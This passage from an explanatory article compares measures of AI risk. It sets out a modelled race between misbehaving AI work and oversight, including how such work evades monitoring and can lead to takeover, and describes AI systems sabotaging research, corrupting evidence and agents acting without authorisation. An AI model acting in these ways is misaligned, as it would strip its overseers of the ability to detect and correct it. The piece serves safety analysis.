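Cooperation between agents has the opposite effect. METR judged that the agents in July reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents took risks that ruined their own tasks. A single agent's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to what a group of 1,200 can do.

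Finally, such arguments don't hold for long. At the latest doubling time, even a fourfold margin lasts only about seven months, which fits METR's warning about "the coming months".

### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, introduces a mathematical model intended to forecast how the balance between AI misbehaviour and oversight will change. Counts and company assessments don't provide such a forecast. The model divides the work AI does to build new AI into two parts. *Cooperative* work helps people oversee and correct future systems, while *uncooperative* work makes future systems harder to oversee and more likely to produce successors like themselves.

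Uncooperative work comes from two sources. *Leakage* happens when people or cooperative AI systems produce it by accident, for example through a badly designed reward. *Self-propagation* happens when uncooperative work leads to more of the same. EleutherAI writes the amount from both sources, before any correction, as

G = k_c q_c + k_h q_h + k_u q_u

Here q_c and q_u are the cooperative and uncooperative shares of AI work, and q_h is the amount of human work relative to AI work. The first two terms are leakage from AI and from people, and the third is self-propagation. EleutherAI's central estimate is that k_u is 1, which means uncooperative work reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative work does, apart from leakage.

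Developers detect and fix a fraction O of this work, which leaves

F_u = (1 − O) G

The total amount of new work is

F = q_c + q_h + k_u q_u − δ O G

where δ is the share of corrected work that is thrown away, as when a filter blocks an output. The rest becomes cooperative. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new work:

q_u′ = γ (F_u / F − q_u)

The prime symbol (′) means the rate of change with respect to the logarithm of AI work, rather than per year. The constant γ, set to 1.75, reflects how quickly new models replace old ones. Human work stays fixed while AI work grows, so q_h′ = −q_h.

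For example, suppose AI work consists of 95 cooperative units and 5 uncooperative ones, and ignore human work. With 4% leakage, the cooperative units produce 3.8 uncooperative units by accident, and the uncooperative ones produce 5 more, for a total of 8.8. If developers fix 40% of these, 5.3 remain. With δ at 0.7, total new work is 97.5 units, so the uncooperative share moves from 5% towards 5.4%. With 2% leakage, it would move towards 4.2%.

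The fraction O also changes over time. It depends on how much misbehaviour developers have documented but not fixed (b), how much they have fixed (s), and how much escapes them (e):

O = s / (b + s + e)

b′ = F_m / F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = F_e / F − e

The constant ρ is the speed at which developers fix known problems. The other two quantities describe new monitoring and new ways for misbehaviour to escape it:

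F_m = c_m (q_c + q_h / a_h)

F_e = c_0 F + a_e c_m q_u

Cooperative AI and people produce monitoring at a rate c_m, and a_h is how much better AI is at monitoring than people. Misbehaviour becomes harder to see partly because AI systems grow more complex (c_0) and partly because uncooperative work helps it evade detection (a_e). This creates a feedback loop, since uncooperative work weakens monitoring and so lets more uncooperative work through.

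EleutherAI starts the uncooperative share at 5%. On the central path, the share passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as high risk, about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to building AI. It eventually settles at about 25%.

| Change to the central estimates | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% more effective | Full takeover |
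| Self-propagation about 30% less effective | Just under 10% |
| Leakage halved | Just under 10% |
| Detection and repair 3–6 times as effective | Just under 10% |

The central path is already close to the point at which the feedback loop sustains itself, so a tiny change in one direction leads to takeover, while getting below the high-risk line takes a large change in the other. Nobody can currently measure self-propagation to within 3 or 4%, so the model cannot be used to distinguish a stable 25% from a takeover.

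The model's author puts little weight on its results as predictions, for several reasons. The model's starting value of 5% counts all of today's misbehaviour as reproducing itself, although almost none of it does. If only a fraction ever does, the uncooperative share stays small. The model also holds the rates of leakage and self-propagation constant, but both will probably change as AI takes over more of the work. Finally, it assumes that developers never mistake good behaviour for bad and "correct" it.

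The 25% figure is outside the range EleutherAI designed the model for. With an uncooperative share that large, companies might move money from growth to safety, or the uncooperative systems might start actively working against the others, and the equations include neither possibility. It is therefore better to read the result as "passes 10%" than as a forecast of 25%.

Observed misbehaviour only partly indicates whether the world is on a good or bad path, because developers can detect a smaller share of misbehaviour as the true amount rises. In EleutherAI's simulations, every good path looked almost the same as some bad path, though many bad paths gave a visible warning.

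### Green, orange and red

The author thinks such a model would be more useful as part of a warning system than as a forecast. In the proposed system, green means that the risk of takeover is low, measurements are reliable and there is room for error. Orange means that the risk is still low and measurable but conditions have worsened, so governments or companies must act to get back to green. Red means that either the measurements are failing or the risk is too high.

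The scheme is meant to give accurate measurements only in green and orange. In red, uncooperative systems might be strong enough to corrupt the evidence, so a reassuring measurement would be weak evidence of safety. While uncooperative systems remain a small minority, they would find it hard to stop others from discovering what they were doing. For example, a group that can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research probably cannot block a whole line of work.

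The orange zone has to be wide enough to allow time for a response. Suppose orange covers uncooperative shares from 5% to 10%, and the share rises by one percentage point every three months. If auditors need six months to notice that it has passed 5% and companies need another six to respond, the share will have reached 9% by then. If it rises twice as fast, it will have reached 13%, which is well into the red zone. Faster AI development would therefore require quicker audits or an earlier alarm.

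The scheme also has to start in green. The model cannot be used to establish that it does, so other evidence is needed, perhaps an assessment like METR's. Systems that wait for a rare opportunity are the hardest case, because their numbers could grow while every measurement stayed green. The author answers that the much larger cooperative side would probably discover the same strategies first, but admits that this is not proof.

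### Speed, objectivity and assumptions

| | Incident counts | METR's company assessment | EleutherAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Could be available within minutes | Published in May about February and March | Looks years ahead, but needs later audits of old models to improve its inputs |
| Objectivity | Written scoring rules, but users choose what to post | Expert judgement, using access that companies grant | Anyone can rerun it, but several inputs are educated guesses |
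| Sensitivity to assumptions | Requiring a score of 6 instead of 5 removes 74% of incidents | Changes with the type of rogue deployment and how much monitors can read | A 3–4% change in self-propagation leads to takeover |

Changing the cut-off for what counts as an incident changes the count, but need not change its growth rate as much. METR's doubling time is similarly robust to errors in task length. EleutherAI's model lacks this robustness because a small error in one of its growth rates compounds with every generation of AI.

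It is also hard to report an incident both quickly and in depth. CLTR could record a post about a break-in on the day it appeared. METR's report on the July attack came out more than six weeks later and still didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months.

The July attack suggests that threat assessments like METR's handle rare, serious events better than incident counts or averages do. The attack adds at most one incident to CLTR's total, and 700 agents would hardly change EleutherAI's average across all AI development work. METR's May assessment identified unauthorised activity by groups of agents as the main threat and warned that it would soon become harder to stop. That forecast was vague enough that few outcomes could have contradicted it, but it drew attention to the right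 kind of event two months before the attack.
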